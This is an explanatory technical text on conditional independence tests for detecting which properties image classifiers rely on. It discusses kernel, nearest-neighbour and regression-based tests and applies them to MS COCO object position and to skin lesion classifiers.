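Multiplying by H removes the row and column averages. The trace tr is then large if pairs of inputs that are unusually similar in the property are also unusually similar in the score. A very large kernel width σ makes HSIC nearly proportional to the squared covariance, so it mostly detects linear relations, while a very small σ makes each input similar only to itself. A common rule is to set σ to the median distance between samples.

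The conditional form, cHSIC, starts from an extension of the partial covariance,

$$\Sigma_{XP\cdot Y} = \Sigma_{XP} - \Sigma_{XY}\,\Sigma_{YY}^{-1}\,\Sigma_{YP}.$$

When X, P and Y are single numbers, the second term is the part of the covariance between X and P that a linear function of Y accounts for. cHSIC applies the same formula to a large family of smooth functions of X, P and Y, and its statistic measures the size of the result.

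**RCoT**, the randomized conditional correlation test, is a faster approximation to this kind of test. Strobl, Visweswaran and Zhang (2017), in *Approximate Kernel-based Conditional Independence Tests for Fast Non-Parametric Causal Discovery*, replace each kernel with a few random waves of the form √2 cos(wx + b). They use five waves for each of the two quantities under test and 25 for the conditioning variable. They then regress each of the first ten waves on the 25 conditioning waves and keep the residuals. The statistic is the number of samples times the sum of the squares of the 5 × 5 = 25 covariances between the two quantities' residuals. The p-value comes from a formula for large samples, so the test requires no shuffling. RCoT processed a million samples in about six seconds, whereas the full kernel test ran out of memory at 5,000.

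RCoT averages the covariances over the conditioning variable, so dependence in one class can cancel dependence in another. Strobl and colleagues construct an example with three yes-or-no variables, which we can read as property, decision and label. Class 0 makes up 20% of the data. In that class, property and decision are both 0 with probability 0.20, where independence would give 0.15. In class 1, they are both 0 with probability 0.1075, where independence would give 0.12. Weighted by class size, the excess in class 0 and the shortfall in class 1 are both 0.01, so they cancel. The same happens for the other three combinations of values.

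Strobl and colleagues expect such cases to be rare, which is plausible for RCoT because the cancellation has to occur at every combination of values. In the sharp-photograph example, scores are high in class 1 and low in class 0, so the two trends affect different scores and RCoT could detect them. If the label is categorical, computing an ordinary HSIC in each class and adding the results avoids the problem, because HSIC is never negative.

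**CMIknn** estimates conditional mutual information, the information that X and P share beyond what the label already provides. It is zero exactly when they are conditionally independent. In terms of the entropy H, a measure of uncertainty,

$$I(X; P \mid Y) = H_{XY} + H_{PY} - H_{Y} - H_{XPY}.$$

Runge (2017), in *Conditional independence testing based on a nearest-neighbor estimator of conditional mutual information*, estimates this by counting neighbours. For each input i, the method finds the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour when all three quantities count. It then counts how many inputs lie within that distance when only Y counts, when X and Y count, and when P and Y count. The estimate is

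$$\hat I = \psi(k) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\psi(k_{Y,i}) - \psi(k_{XY,i}) - \psi(k_{PY,i})\right],$$

where ψ, the digamma function, is close to the logarithm for large counts. The formula compares proportions. Suppose that, among the inputs with a similar label, a fifth are close in the property and a quarter are close in the score. Under independence, about a twentieth should be close in both, and the logarithms then add up to roughly zero.

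To compute the p-value, Runge's test repeatedly gives each input the property value of one of its nearest neighbours in the conditioning variable, usually chosen from the nearest five to ten. Runge designed the test for continuous data. It adds a little random noise to break ties and then replaces all values with their ranks. With class labels, this would put the inputs of each class in an arbitrary order, so distances in the label would be mostly noise. *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (2026), a survey, lists newer nearest-neighbour estimators for data that mixes categories and continuous values. According to *Fourier Feature Methods for Nonlinear Causal Discovery* (2026), the causal-learn library's version of RCIT, a random-wave test closely related to RCoT, does not directly support discrete variables.

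**FCIT**, which the 8 × 8 experiment used, measures dependence by prediction. One decision tree predicts the score from the label alone, and another predicts it from the label and the property. If the property adds nothing, the second tree should not be more accurate. *Fast Conditional Independence Test for Vector Variables with Large Sample Sizes* describes repeating this on eight random splits of the data, each with a tenth held out for testing. A one-tailed t-test then checks whether the squared error is smaller with the property than without it. The t-test assumes the eight results are independent, but they are not, because the splits reuse the same data.

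FCIT also misses a property that changes only the spread of the scores. If the score has the same average at every value of the property but varies more at high values, the best prediction and its squared error stay the same. The test becomes reliable somewhere between 1,000 and 10,000 samples.

Sen, Suresh and colleagues (2017), in *Model-Powered Conditional Independence Test*, describe a test that can also detect dependence affecting only the spread. They exchange values of one quantity between nearest neighbours in the conditioning variable, then train a classifier to distinguish the altered data from the original. If it succeeds, the two quantities are dependent. With a continuous conditioning variable, neighbours are never quite equal, so the classifier can do slightly better than chance even under independence. With a categorical label, the values could come from another input of the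 same class, which removes this source of error.

Published comparisons don't help much in choosing among these tests. Strobl and colleagues found RCoT at least as good as its rivals, Runge found CMIknn better calibrated, and the FCIT paper found FCIT best overall and reported high false alarm rates for RCIT. Each comparison favoured its authors' own test, and all used continuous conditioning variables, so they show little about conditioning on a class label.

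### Shuffling across classes

In their 2021 study of skin lesions, Reimers and colleagues used partial correlation and HSIC with a weaker kind of shuffling. They subtracted the class means from the property and the score, then shuffled all the residuals together. Subtracting the means removes differences in average between the classes but leaves differences in spread.

Suppose that there are two equally common classes, and that X and P are independent normal variables within each. Both have standard deviation 1 in one class and 3 in the other. The classifier's score is thus unrelated to the property within either class. After we subtract the class means, a large residual in X suggests that the input belongs to the more variable class, where large residuals in P are also common. We can write the residuals as sA and sB, where A and B are independent standard normal variables and s is 1 or 3.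 Then

$$\mathrm{Cov}(X_{|Y}^2, P_{|Y}^2) = \mathrm{Var}(s^2) = \frac{1 + 81}{2} - 5^2 = 16,$$

$$\mathrm{Var}(X_{|Y}^2) = 3 \cdot \frac{1 + 81}{2} - 5^2 = 98.$$

The squared residuals have a correlation of 16/98, or about 0.16. HSIC can detect this kind of dependence, so with enough data it will indicate that the classifier relies on X.

Partial correlation also gives too many false alarms here, even though the residuals are uncorrelated. The sample correlation has a variance of about 1.64/n, but shuffling across classes gives a variance of only 1/n. At a significance level of 0.01, the real false alarm rate is about 4.4%. If the property varied more in one class and the score varied more in the other, the test would reject too rarely and lose power. Shuffling within each class avoids both errors.

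Unequal spreads are likely. A classifier may give nearly all benign moles a score close to zero while its scores for melanomas range widely. In the 2021 study, Reimers and colleagues tested 23 classifier outputs on three negative controls, such as the orientation of the lesion in the picture. At a significance level of 0.01, HSIC flagged 7 of the 69 combinations, FCIT flagged 1 and partial correlation flagged none. The shuffling scheme may explain some of HSIC's seven detections, but many of these classifiers are closely related, so the detections are not independent.

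### Why no test works for every continuous distribution

Shah and Peters (2018), in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, prove that conditional independence is untestable in general when the conditioning variable Z is continuous. If a test's false alarm rate is at most α for every continuous distribution in which X and P are independent given Z, then its chance of detecting any particular dependence is also at most α. Such a test does no better than raising an alarm at random with probability α. The theorem holds at every sample size, even if all the variables are bounded.

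The proof starts with a distribution in which X and P are dependent given Z. It rounds X to a fixed number of digits and writes these at the far end of Z, say from the thirtieth decimal place onwards. The new Z is almost identical to the old one, so a test will give nearly the same results on both. But the new Z contains the rounded X, so X adds no information about P once the new Z is known, and the two are conditionally independent. (A little added noise keeps the distribution continuous.) A test that rarely reports dependence in this second case must therefore also rarely report it in the first.

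In *On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice*, He, Pogodin and colleagues (2025) give a concrete example in which two quantities are each the sum of the thirtieth decimal digit of Z and separate noise. The two quantities look strongly dependent and Z looks irrelevant, yet they are independent given Z. Nobody would expect real data to behave this way, but the theorem shows that a test must assume something about how smoothly the distributions change with Z, because a sample typically contains only one observation at each value of a continuous variable.

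The theorem requires Z to be continuous, though X and P may be discrete. Shah and Peters note that if Z takes only two values, one can test for ordinary independence at each value and combine the results. Class labels are usually discrete, so the theorem does not apply to most uses of the label-conditioned test. In those cases, within-class shuffling has an exact false alarm rate and real power to detect dependence. The theorem did apply to the 8 × 8 experiment, where the label α was continuous.

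### Holding a continuous quantity fixed as well

The difficulty returns if an analyst wants to hold a continuous variable fixed as well as the label. In the earlier example of height and volume, comparing objects of the same class and volume would prevent the false alarm, but no two objects have exactly the same volume.

One option is to sort the objects into bins by volume and shuffle within each bin. *Local permutation tests for conditional independence* (2021) shows that this method's validity depends on how much the binning distorts the distribution. Wide bins leave some variation in volume, which can cause false alarms, while narrow bins leave few objects to shuffle.

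Another option is regression. Shah and Peters propose the generalised covariance measure, which predicts both X and P from Z and multiplies the two prediction errors for each input:

$$R_i = \bigl(x_i - \hat f(z_i)\bigr)\bigl(p_i - \hat g(z_i)\bigr), \qquad T = \frac{\sqrt{n}\;\bar R}{\mathrm{sd}(R)}.$$

Under conditional independence, T approaches a standard normal distribution if the product of the two regressions' mean squared errors shrinks faster than 1/n and some milder conditions hold. Each regression's error can therefore shrink fairly slowly as n grows. Dividing by the spread of the residual products also corrects the error that unequal spreads caused for partial correlation. But the measure detects dependence only if the covariance averaged over Z is nonzero. He and colleagues construct a case in which the covariance follows a sine wave in Z and averages to zero, so the measure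 cannot detect the dependence at any sample size.

Kernel tests can detect such patterns, but they too rely on regression. *Practical Kernel Tests of Conditional Independence* (Pogodin, Schrab and colleagues, 2024) traces the tests' excess false alarms to bias in the regressions. If both regressions miss some of Z's influence, their errors vary together and look like dependence between X and P. Pogodin and colleagues reduce the bias by splitting the data, using auxiliary data for the regressions and, where possible, choosing simpler families of functions.

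He and colleagues found that these errors can still be large. In two simulations with several conditioning variables, a kernel test had false alarm rates of 0.21 and 0.10, against an intended 0.05. The higher rate occurred when the same variable drove both the regressions and the dependence being tested. They also showed that tuning the kernel on Z for greater power can raise the false alarm rate, because the tuning may pick out the regression errors. More test data does not help if the regressions stay the same, since a larger sample makes even a small bias statistically significant.

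This problem disappears when Z is only a two-valued label. A regression on the label then has to estimate only two averages, and the analyst can shuffle within the classes instead of relying on a formula for chance variation. In *Sequential Kernel-based Conditional Independence Testing via Adaptive Betting*, He and Sutherland (2026) extend the kernel approach to tests by betting. They say it is an open question whether any useful test for continuous Z can achieve even a weaker guarantee, in which the false alarm rate approaches the intended level separately for each distribution.

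### A network with 100 inputs

In *Investigating Neural Network Training on a Feature Level using Conditional Independence* (2022), Penzel, Reimers and colleagues applied the label-conditioned test after every round of training to see how reliance changes. They used RCoT, CMIknn and cHSIC (with 1,000 within-class shuffles), and counted a property as used if at least two of the three gave a p-value below 0.01.

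In the first experiment, each input is a list of 100 numbers. In the positive class, all of them are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. In the negative class, either the first or the last number, chosen at random, has its sign flipped. Only these two numbers help tell the classes apart. The network has three hidden layers and was trained on 10,000 examples. The tests used another 1,000.

Before training, the tests flagged 26% of the inputs. After about 13 rounds, the network had learned a nearly straight boundary between the classes, with an accuracy close to that of a linear classifier, 0.869. This is about what one would expect, since adding the two relevant numbers and comparing the sum with 0.5 gives the right answer 87.5% of the time. At this stage the tests flagged the two relevant inputs and one other, which Penzel and colleagues attribute to a slight tilt in the boundary. After about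 30 rounds the boundary began to bend, and from round 45 the tests flagged only the two relevant inputs.

The experiment is a good test of the method because the other 98 numbers are independent of one another and of the two relevant ones, so confounding involving them cannot explain an alarm. But the two relevant numbers depend on each other in the negative class, where exactly one of them is negative, so a network that used only one could cause an alarm for both.

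The share of inputs with a detectable influence on the score fell from 26% to 2% because training concentrated that influence on the two inputs that matter. The tests can miss other inputs that the network relies on. An untrained network has random weights, so all 100 inputs almost certainly affect its score. If they contributed equally and independently to its variance, each would have a correlation of 0.1 with the score. With 1,000 examples, a simple correlation test at the 0.01 level needs a correlation of about 0.08 for significance, so it would miss many inputs with slightly smaller weights. Training is also unlikely to reduce the influence of the 98 irrelevant inputs to exactly zero.

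### Threes, eights and the majority vote

The second experiment used a small convolutional network that learned to distinguish handwritten threes from eights. Penzel and colleagues tested 20 properties, each of which was an image's cosine distance from a typical example of some class. This distance depends on the angle between two images treated as lists of pixel values. Ten of the typical examples were digits and ten were items of clothing, such as a sandal or a coat.

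CMIknn flagged nearly all 20 properties throughout training, while cHSIC and RCoT flagged fewer. According to the majority vote, the network used most of the properties at first and fewer than half at the end. In the later stages it relied mainly on the distances to the typical three, eight and six. Its reliance on the six was unexpected. The vote also still flagged about as many clothing distances as digit distances.

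Penzel and colleagues regard the CMIknn result as a failure of that test and cite Shah and Peters, who proved that every such test must fail on some distributions. But that theorem is about continuous conditioning variables, and the label here has two values. Another possible explanation is that all 20 distances come from the same pixels, so thicker strokes or a slant could change many of them at once and also change the score. If so, most of the distances do depend on the score within each class, and CMIknn correctly detected this dependence while the other tests lacked the power to. Even then, dependence would not show that the network relies on each distance, because the distances are so closely related.

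Shuffling the property's values within each class and running CMIknn on the result could separate these explanations. The shuffling removes any dependence within a class, so every positive result is false. At a significance level of 0.01, about one run in a hundred should give a false positive. A much higher rate would confirm that the test had failed.

The case for a majority vote is that different tests make different mistakes. If three tests each have a false alarm rate of 0.01 and err independently, the chance that at least two of them raise a false alarm together is

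$$3 \times 0.01^2 \times 0.99 + 0.01^3 \approx 0.0003,$$

or 0.03%. With 98 irrelevant inputs, a single test would produce about one false alarm per round of training, and such a vote would produce about one in 34 rounds.

However, the three tests use the same data, so a chance pattern that causes a false alarm in one is likely to cause one in the others. If all three always gave false alarms together, the vote would have the same false alarm rate as a single test, 1%. The highest possible rate is 1.5%, which occurs if exactly two tests err at a time and each of the three possible pairs does so with probability 0.5%. These figures assume that each test has a false alarm rate of 1%, which is only approximately true for RCoT and CMIknn.

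In the 2021 skin lesion study, at least two of the three tests found dependence in only 1 of the 69 combinations with uninformative properties. A majority vote would have removed six of HSIC's seven alarms, which supports voting when one of the tests is badly calibrated. Voting also reduces power, because it misses a real dependence whose shape only one test can detect.

When the label is categorical, an analyst can combine several tests without this drawback by converting each test's statistic to a p-value and using the smallest p-value as a new statistic. Recomputing this minimum for every within-class shuffle shows how small it gets by chance. The false alarm rate stays exact, and a strong result from any one of the tests can be enough to detect a dependence.

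## Object position in everyday photographs

An object's position in a photograph doesn't change what the object is, so most people would want a classifier to ignore it. A direct check would need photographs in which every kind of object appears about equally often in every place. Reimers considers such a dataset infeasible for a classifier with 80 classes. In 2020, Reimers and colleagues instead applied the label-conditioned test to photographs from MS COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes.

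The labels in MS COCO list which of 80 kinds of object appear in each photograph, about three on average. The dataset also has a segmentation of each object, which marks the pixels the object covers. Objects in MS COCO can appear anywhere in the frame, whereas in ImageNet, another large collection, they are usually near the centre.

### Two classifiers and six properties

The experiment compares two classifiers that give each photograph a separate score for every class. The first is ML-GCN. Chen, Wei and colleagues designed it to use the tendency of some objects to appear together (*Multi-Label Image Recognition with Graph Convolutional Networks*, 2019). ML-GCN computes 2,048 visual features at each location in a 14 × 14 grid, then keeps only the highest value of each feature, without its location.

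The second, SRN, comes from *Learning Spatial Regularization with Image-level Supervisions for Multi-label Image Classification* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2017). It is meant to learn spatial relations between objects. For each class, it computes a 14 × 14 map of where the object is likely to be. One of its later layers has filters as large as the whole map, so each location has its own weight. SRN averages the result with the score of an ordinary image network.

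Reimers used the trained weights Chen and colleagues provided for ML-GCN. For SRN he mentions only the published code, so the network he tested may differ from the one Zhu and colleagues evaluated.

Reimers and colleagues computed the properties from the segmentations. An object's area is the fraction of the image it covers, and its position is its centre of mass. If a photograph contained several objects of the same class, they added the areas and used the combined centre of mass. Two sheep at opposite edges therefore have a position in the middle, where there may be no sheep. They derived five properties from the position: the horizontal and vertical coordinates, the left or right half, the top or bottom half, and the direction from the centre of the image.

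They tested each property for each class with RCoT, the random-wave test described earlier, on the 2014 validation set of about 40,500 images. An absent object has no position and an area of zero, so only the images that contain the object can provide evidence of dependence. Because they ran many tests, they chose a significance level of 0.001. If the test is well calibrated, that gives an average of 0.08 false alarms across the 80 classes for each property and classifier. The table shows the number of classes in which they found a significant dependence.

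| Property | ML-GCN | SRN |
|---|---|---|
| Area | 73 | 69 |
| Left or right half | 1 | 1 |
| Horizontal position | 10 | 16 |
| Top or bottom half | 25 | 32 |
| Vertical position | 51 | 54 |
| Direction from the centre | 24 | 31 |

Reimers and colleagues expected an object's area to matter, because large objects are easier to recognise. They hoped that position would not matter, but they conclude that ML-GCN's recognition of an object depends on where the object is in the image.

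### Why left and right matter so little

Chen and colleagues randomly flipped training images from left to right. This teaches a network to give an image and its mirror image similar scores, but the scores can still depend on an object's distance from the centre. For example, a network could give lower scores to objects one fifth and four fifths of the way across the frame, which are equally far from the centre, than to an object in the middle. The horizontal coordinate would then matter, because it determines the distance from the centre, but the left or right half would not. This fits the counts of 10 and 1 for ML-GCN. Partial correlation would miss such a symmetric pattern, but RCoT can detect it.

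Part of the difference may arise because knowing which half of the image an object is in gives less information than knowing its coordinate. For ML-GCN, vertical position matters in 51 classes, but the top or bottom half matters in only 25. A similar proportional loss would reduce the count for horizontal position from 10 classes to about 5 for ML-GCN and from 16 to about 9 for SRN. The left or right half actually matters in only 1 class for each model, so the loss of information is probably not the whole explanation.

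SRN shows the same pattern, although Zhu and colleagues mention only cropping and resizing as ways they varied the training images. They may have flipped the images too. The photographs themselves could also produce the pattern, since most everyday scenes look about as natural when mirrored but very unnatural upside down.

For both classifiers, the left or right half mattered only for the class "mouse", meaning the computer accessory. This agreement is weak confirmation because both were tested on the same photographs, but a real dependence is plausible. Most people use a mouse with their right hand, so mice in the right half of a photograph may more often be next to a keyboard. A classifier that relied on the keyboard, rather than on the mouse's position, could then score the two groups of photographs differently. This could happen even if it scored mirror images identically, because one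 group is not the mirror image of the other.

### When position and area vary together

The same problem could affect the other positional results. The derivation of the test assumes that, within a class, the property being tested is independent of everything else the classifier uses. Photographs often violate this assumption. For instance, objects on the ground tend to appear larger and lower in the frame when they are closer to the camera.

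Some of the connection between position and area is geometric. If an object is fully inside the frame and spans 80% of the frame's width, its middle must be between 40% and 60% of the way across, whereas a small object can be almost anywhere. Large objects are therefore closer to the centre on average. A classifier that relied on area and ignored position would give these central objects higher scores. Its scores would vary with the horizontal coordinate but would not differ between the left and right halves, which is also what the flipping explanation predicts.

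A simple calculation shows how strong such an effect can be. Let X be an object's position and A its area, both rescaled to have variance 1, with a correlation of 0.5 within the class. Suppose that the classifier ignores position and its score is

$$P = A + e,$$

where e is noise of variance 1 that is independent of both A and X. The covariance between X and P is 0.5, the same as between X and A, and the variance of P is 2. The correlation is therefore

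$$\frac{0.5}{\sqrt{1 \times 2}} \approx 0.35.$$

Holding the label fixed does not remove the correlation between position and the score, because the calculation already concerns a single class. If we also hold area fixed, the correlation disappears, because only e then varies in the score and e is independent of position. The correlation between P and A is 1/√2, or about 0.707, so the numerator of the partial correlation given area is 0.354 − 0.5 × 0.707 = 0.

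According to Reimers and colleagues, an object appears in 1,267 images on average. With that many images, a correlation of only about 0.09 is significant at the 0.001 level in an ordinary correlation test. In the example, a correlation of 0.13 between position and area would be enough to produce a correlation that large. Since area matters in 73 classes for ML-GCN, weak connections between area and position could account for many of the 51 classes in which vertical position matters, but the counts alone do not show how many.

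A correlation between properties can also hide real reliance on position. Suppose the score is

$$P = A - 0.5X + e.$$

The classifier now relies on position, but the covariance between X and P is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, so a linear test doesn't detect this reliance unless we hold area fixed. The correlation is then about −0.40. Accounting for area can therefore reveal reliance on position as well as remove false positives.

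*Is CLIP Cross-Eyed?* (Chew, Huang and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that the distinction matters in practice. The study used CLIP and related models, which match images to text descriptions. In one set of photographs, an object was either on a table or chair, which put it near the centre of the picture, or beside or under the furniture, which put it off-centre. The models had to choose the description that named both the object and the furniture. For four of the models, accuracy was 17.5 to 55.2 percentage points lower when the object was off-centre. The object's size and context also varied in these photographs.

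Chew and colleagues then pasted small pictures of single objects, all at a fixed size, onto textured backgrounds, either in the centre or near the edge. For the same four models, the accuracy gap between centre and edge was only 2.1 to 4.5 points. Some of the reduction may come from the different task, and accuracy was at most about 35% even in the centre, which left less room for a drop. Position made a difference in both cases, but the earlier, larger gap would be a poor estimate of the effect of position alone.

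### Holding area fixed as well

Reimers and colleagues did not condition on area, although they had already computed it for every object. The additional test would be

$$X \perp P \mid Y, A,$$

where X is position and Y the label. It would compare photographs that contain the same kind of object at the same size, and ask whether the score still varies with position. RCoT accepts several conditioning variables at once, so this would require no new annotations and no changes to the classifiers.

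The result would be harder to trust than the original test's. Area is continuous, so the analyst would need bins or regressions, which carry the risk of false alarms described earlier.

The photographs must also contain objects of similar area at different positions in the frame. An object that fills most of the frame can hardly be off-centre, so most of the evidence would come from smaller objects. A finding that position matters for small objects may not hold for large ones.

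The recorded area may also differ from the aspect of size that the classifier uses. For a flock of sheep, the score might depend on the size of the largest animal, whereas the recorded area is the total for the flock. Suppose the recorded area in the first example equals A plus independent noise of variance 0.25. Holding the recorded area fixed then reduces the correlation between position and score from 0.35 to about 0.10. With 1,267 images, a correlation of 0.10 is still more likely than not to be significant at the 0.001 level.

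Besides area, position may vary with other possible confounders, such as the background, the number of objects, and whether something hides part of the object. An analyst could hold these fixed too, but each added control leaves fewer comparable photographs and makes the regressions harder.

Controlling for some additional properties would create new false alarms. For instance, an object's size and position both affect whether the edge of the frame cuts it off. Even if size and position were independent across all objects, they would be dependent among cut-off objects, since a small object must be very close to the edge to be cut off. If only cut-off objects were compared, a classifier that used only size would therefore appear to use position.

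### What the counts say about the two classifiers

Reimers and colleagues conclude that ML-GCN is preferable to SRN. They argue that an ideal classifier relies on the object, not its position, and that ML-GCN comes closer to this because it relies on area in more classes than SRN does, and on position in fewer.

A count of significant results does not measure effect size. Suppose one classifier's scores correlate with vertical position at 0.10 in 54 classes, and another's at 0.50 in 51. The second has the lower count, but position accounts for 25% of the variance in its scores within those classes, compared with 1% for the first. Reimers and colleagues list a p-value for every class in an appendix, but p-values do not measure effect size either.

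Some of the differences between the counts are also small enough to be due to chance. For vertical position, the counts are 54 classes for SRN and 51 for ML-GCN. The evidence for a real difference would be strongest if the 54 classes included all 51. Even then, if each of the other three classes was equally likely to be counted for either classifier, all three would be counted for the same one with probability 2 × (½)³ = ¼. The largest differences are seven classes, for which the same calculation gives about 0.016. This is stronger evidence, but the calculation assumes the most favourable overlap and treats the classes as independent, although they come from the same photographs.

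Area was not significant for ML-GCN in seven classes: sheep, elephant, bear, giraffe, kite, toaster and hairdryer. Toasters and hairdryers each appear in fewer than 75 images. Reimers and colleagues suggest that the network may recognise them from context, but a simpler explanation is that the test has too little statistical power. With 75 images, a correlation has to reach about 0.37 to be significant at the 0.001 level, four times the threshold for an average class. A correlation of 0.35, as in the worked example, would be missed more often than not.

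For the four animals, Reimers and colleagues speculate that the network detects only parts, such as the eyes. Alternatively, these animals may be so distinctive that their scores are nearly always high and vary little with size. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

The test seems to have missed some dependence in other classes as well. An object's direction from the centre, if measured around the full circle, determines whether the object is in the top or bottom half, so any score that depends on the half must also depend on the direction. Yet for both classifiers, the test found a significant dependence on direction in one fewer class than it did for the half. Unless the extra result for the half was a false alarm, the test failed to detect a real dependence on direction.

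The result for area is also open to interpretation. A classifier that recognised small objects as confidently as large ones would have a low count for area, and most users would consider this an advantage. ML-GCN takes 448 × 448 pixel images and SRN takes 224 × 224 pixel images, so the same object covers four times as many pixels in ML-GCN's input. This may affect how strongly each score depends on area.

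SRN's design gives some independent reason to expect it to rely more on position. Its large filters have a separate weight for each location, while ML-GCN discards the location of each feature's highest value. *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs* (2026) reports that the accuracy of VGG16, an older image network, fell as images were shifted further, but fell less in versions that averaged each feature over all locations. This makes the direction of the difference between SRN and ML-GCN plausible, but not its size. To compare the two properly, one could estimate how strongly each classifier depends on position in each class, take the difference between the classifiers, and resample the photographs to see how uncertain that difference is.

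### Moving one object across the frame

In *ContextShift*, Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar (2026) moved objects within COCO photographs without changing their size, which avoided the correlation between position and area. They selected 1,355 photographs in which one object could be moved without overlapping another, and filled the gap it left with generated background. They then tested five object detectors, which draw a box around each object they find.

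On average, the detectors missed the moved objects 16% more often than the same objects in their original places. The effect ranged from almost no change for the detector YOLO26M to a 41% increase for Faster R-CNN. When Zlotnikov and colleagues instead shrank objects in place, missed detections rose by 106% on average. The two averages are hard to compare because they come from different selections of photographs and there is no natural way to match an amount of shrinking to a given shift. The results for moved objects do show that position can matter when size is constant.

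The effect on confidence was much smaller. Zlotnikov and colleagues compared the confidence of matching boxes before and after the change, using only objects that had at least one such box both times. Confidence fell by only 0.2% on average after a move and by 1.2% after shrinking. With enough photographs, even a change this small could be statistically significant, so a count of significant classes would not show whether the changes were small or large.

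Detectors work differently from whole-image classifiers like ML-GCN. In *Corner Cases*, Fatima, Jung and Keuper (2025) tested five whole-image classifiers on images from ImageNet. They cut out the object, filled the hole, and pasted the object back in the centre or the top right corner, at three sizes. This let them vary size and position separately and measure each effect in percentage points of accuracy.

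The accuracy of ResNet-50, a widely used network, fell from 45.8% to 36.7% when the smallest objects, covering a sixteenth of the image, were moved from the centre to the corner. For the largest objects, covering a quarter of the image, it fell only from 72.4% to 70.2%. Size made a larger difference than position. With objects in the centre, accuracy was almost 27 points higher for the largest than for the smallest. Across the five classifiers, that difference ranged from 20 to 32 points, while moving an object to the corner reduced accuracy by 0.2 to 16 points, depending on the classifier and the object's size.

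These results support the view that classifiers can rely on an object's position, and that its size often matters more. They also suggest that the effect of position depends on size, which a single test per class would not show. Fatima and colleagues tested classifiers trained on ImageNet, where objects are mostly near the center of the image, so the figures do not apply directly to ML-GCN or SRN.

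Neither study explains why vertical position mattered in many more COCO classes than horizontal position did. A move from the centre to the top right corner changes both coordinates, and Zlotnikov and colleagues report a single average for moves in all directions. Moving the same objects horizontally and vertically in separate tests would show whether the classifiers respond differently to the two directions, or whether height in the frame is more closely related to other properties.

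## Skin cancer classifiers, medical signs and patient traits

Dermatologists broadly agree on the visible signs of melanoma, which causes most skin cancer deaths, so researchers can compare the properties a classifier relies on with those a doctor would use. In 2021, Reimers and colleagues made this comparison with the label-conditioned test, examining 23 classifier outputs and twelve properties. Four of the properties are medical signs and four are negative controls. They think a classifier should ignore the other four, which are the patient's age, sex and skin colour, and the coloured patches beside some benign moles.

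The outputs came from two prize-winning designs. The first, by Fábio Perez and colleagues, makes many altered copies of an image, scores each copy, and takes the mean or maximum score. Reimers and colleagues applied it to three types of network, which they trained to recognise either melanoma or seborrheic keratosis, a harmless growth. They varied the number of copies and how the scores were combined, which gave nine classifiers for melanoma and six for seborrheic keratosis. These classifiers are closely related, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent networks would be. The second design, by Nils Gessert and colleagues, combines many networks and gives each image eight scores, one for each kind of lesion. Reimers and colleagues trained a smaller version with five networks.

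The AUC, a common measure of performance, is the probability that a random lesion of the target class gets a higher score than a random lesion of another class. Reimers and colleagues report AUCs of 0.85 to 0.89 for the melanoma classifiers, 0.92 to 0.94 for seborrheic keratosis, and 0.80 to 0.94 for the eight scores.

Most of the tests used HAM10000, a collection of 10,015 skin images in seven classes. Reimers and colleagues ran partial correlation, HSIC and FCIT at a significance level of 0.01, and counted a property as used if at least two of the three tests flagged it.

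### Turning the ABCD rule into numbers

The ABCD rule helps dermatologists tell melanomas from benign moles in magnified images. They score four signs and suspect melanoma if the total exceeds a threshold. Reimers and colleagues replaced the expert's judgement with measurements for the first three signs and used existing annotations for the fourth.

| Sign | Dermatologist's score | Measurement in the study |
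|---|---|---|
| Asymmetry | Number of perpendicular axes (0 to 2) about which the lesion is nearly symmetric | The same count, based only on the outline |
| Border | Number of segments (0 to 8) in which the lesion ends abruptly | 4πA/P², where A is the area and P the perimeter |
| Colour | Number of colours present, out of six | The same count, with a fixed range of hue, saturation and brightness for each colour |
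| Dermoscopic structures | Number of structures present, out of five, such as streaks and globules | The same count, from annotations of 2,594 other images |

The border measurement differs most from the original sign. It is 1 for a circle and lower for ragged outlines, but it ignores how abruptly the lesion changes to normal skin. It is also only about 0.84 for a smooth ellipse twice as long as it is wide, even though the ellipse's border is regular. The border and asymmetry measurements both come from the lesion's outline, and a ragged lesion rarely has matching halves, so a classifier that used only one of these properties could easily appear to use both.

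The colour count also has problems. A single pixel in a colour's range is enough for that colour to count. None of the six ranges covers a brightness between 15% and 40%, so shades between "black" and "dark brown" do not count.

### Negative controls in practice

The first control is the lesion's orientation in the image, and the second is its symmetry about a randomly chosen axis. The third is the image's number in the archive of the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC), which includes HAM10000. The fourth is the digit that the lesion's outline resembles, as classified by a program trained on handwritten digits. Reimers and colleagues chose controls that resemble the other properties in complexity and origin. For example, the image number comes from the archive's records, as age does.

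Four controls and 23 outputs make 92 combinations. Reimers and colleagues report that the majority vote flagged two of them, the image number for the eight-class system's melanoma score and for its mole score. Their table of individual results shows a third, since FCIT and HSIC both flagged random-axis symmetry for vascular lesions. Even with the third, the rate is low, at about 3%.

The two detections for the image number may be correct. A network receives only the pixels, not the file number, but images from the same source have consecutive numbers in the archive. Sources can differ in their cameras, lighting and patients. If a network responds to any of these differences, its scores will vary with the number. The dependence is then real, although the network relies on a property that correlates with the number. The image number is therefore an ambiguous control, because a detection does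 not show whether the test has failed.

Random-axis symmetry is also an imperfect control. Reimers points out that it carries some information about asymmetry, because a perfectly round lesion is symmetric about every axis. HSIC flagged random-axis symmetry for four of the nine melanoma classifiers. All four also appeared to use asymmetry, so these results may be correct too.

It is harder to explain why partial correlation never flagged random-axis symmetry. If asymmetry had a correlation of 0.1 with the melanoma score and 0.5 with random-axis symmetry, and nothing else connected random-axis symmetry to the score, those two would have a correlation of about 0.05. That is twice what a sample of 10,000 images needs for significance at the 0.01 level. The real correlations may be weaker.

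As a cleaner control, an analyst could shuffle the values of a real property, such as age, among lesions of the same class and count how often the tests still flag it.

### Which signs the classifiers appear to use

The table shows how many outputs in each group use a property according to the majority vote.

| Property | Melanoma classifiers (9) | Seborrheic keratosis classifiers (6) | Eight-class scores (8) |
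|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetry | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Border | 9 | 0 | 6 |
| Colour | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Dermoscopic structures | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Age | 9 | 6 | 5 |
| Sex | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Skin colour | 2 | 6 | 6 |

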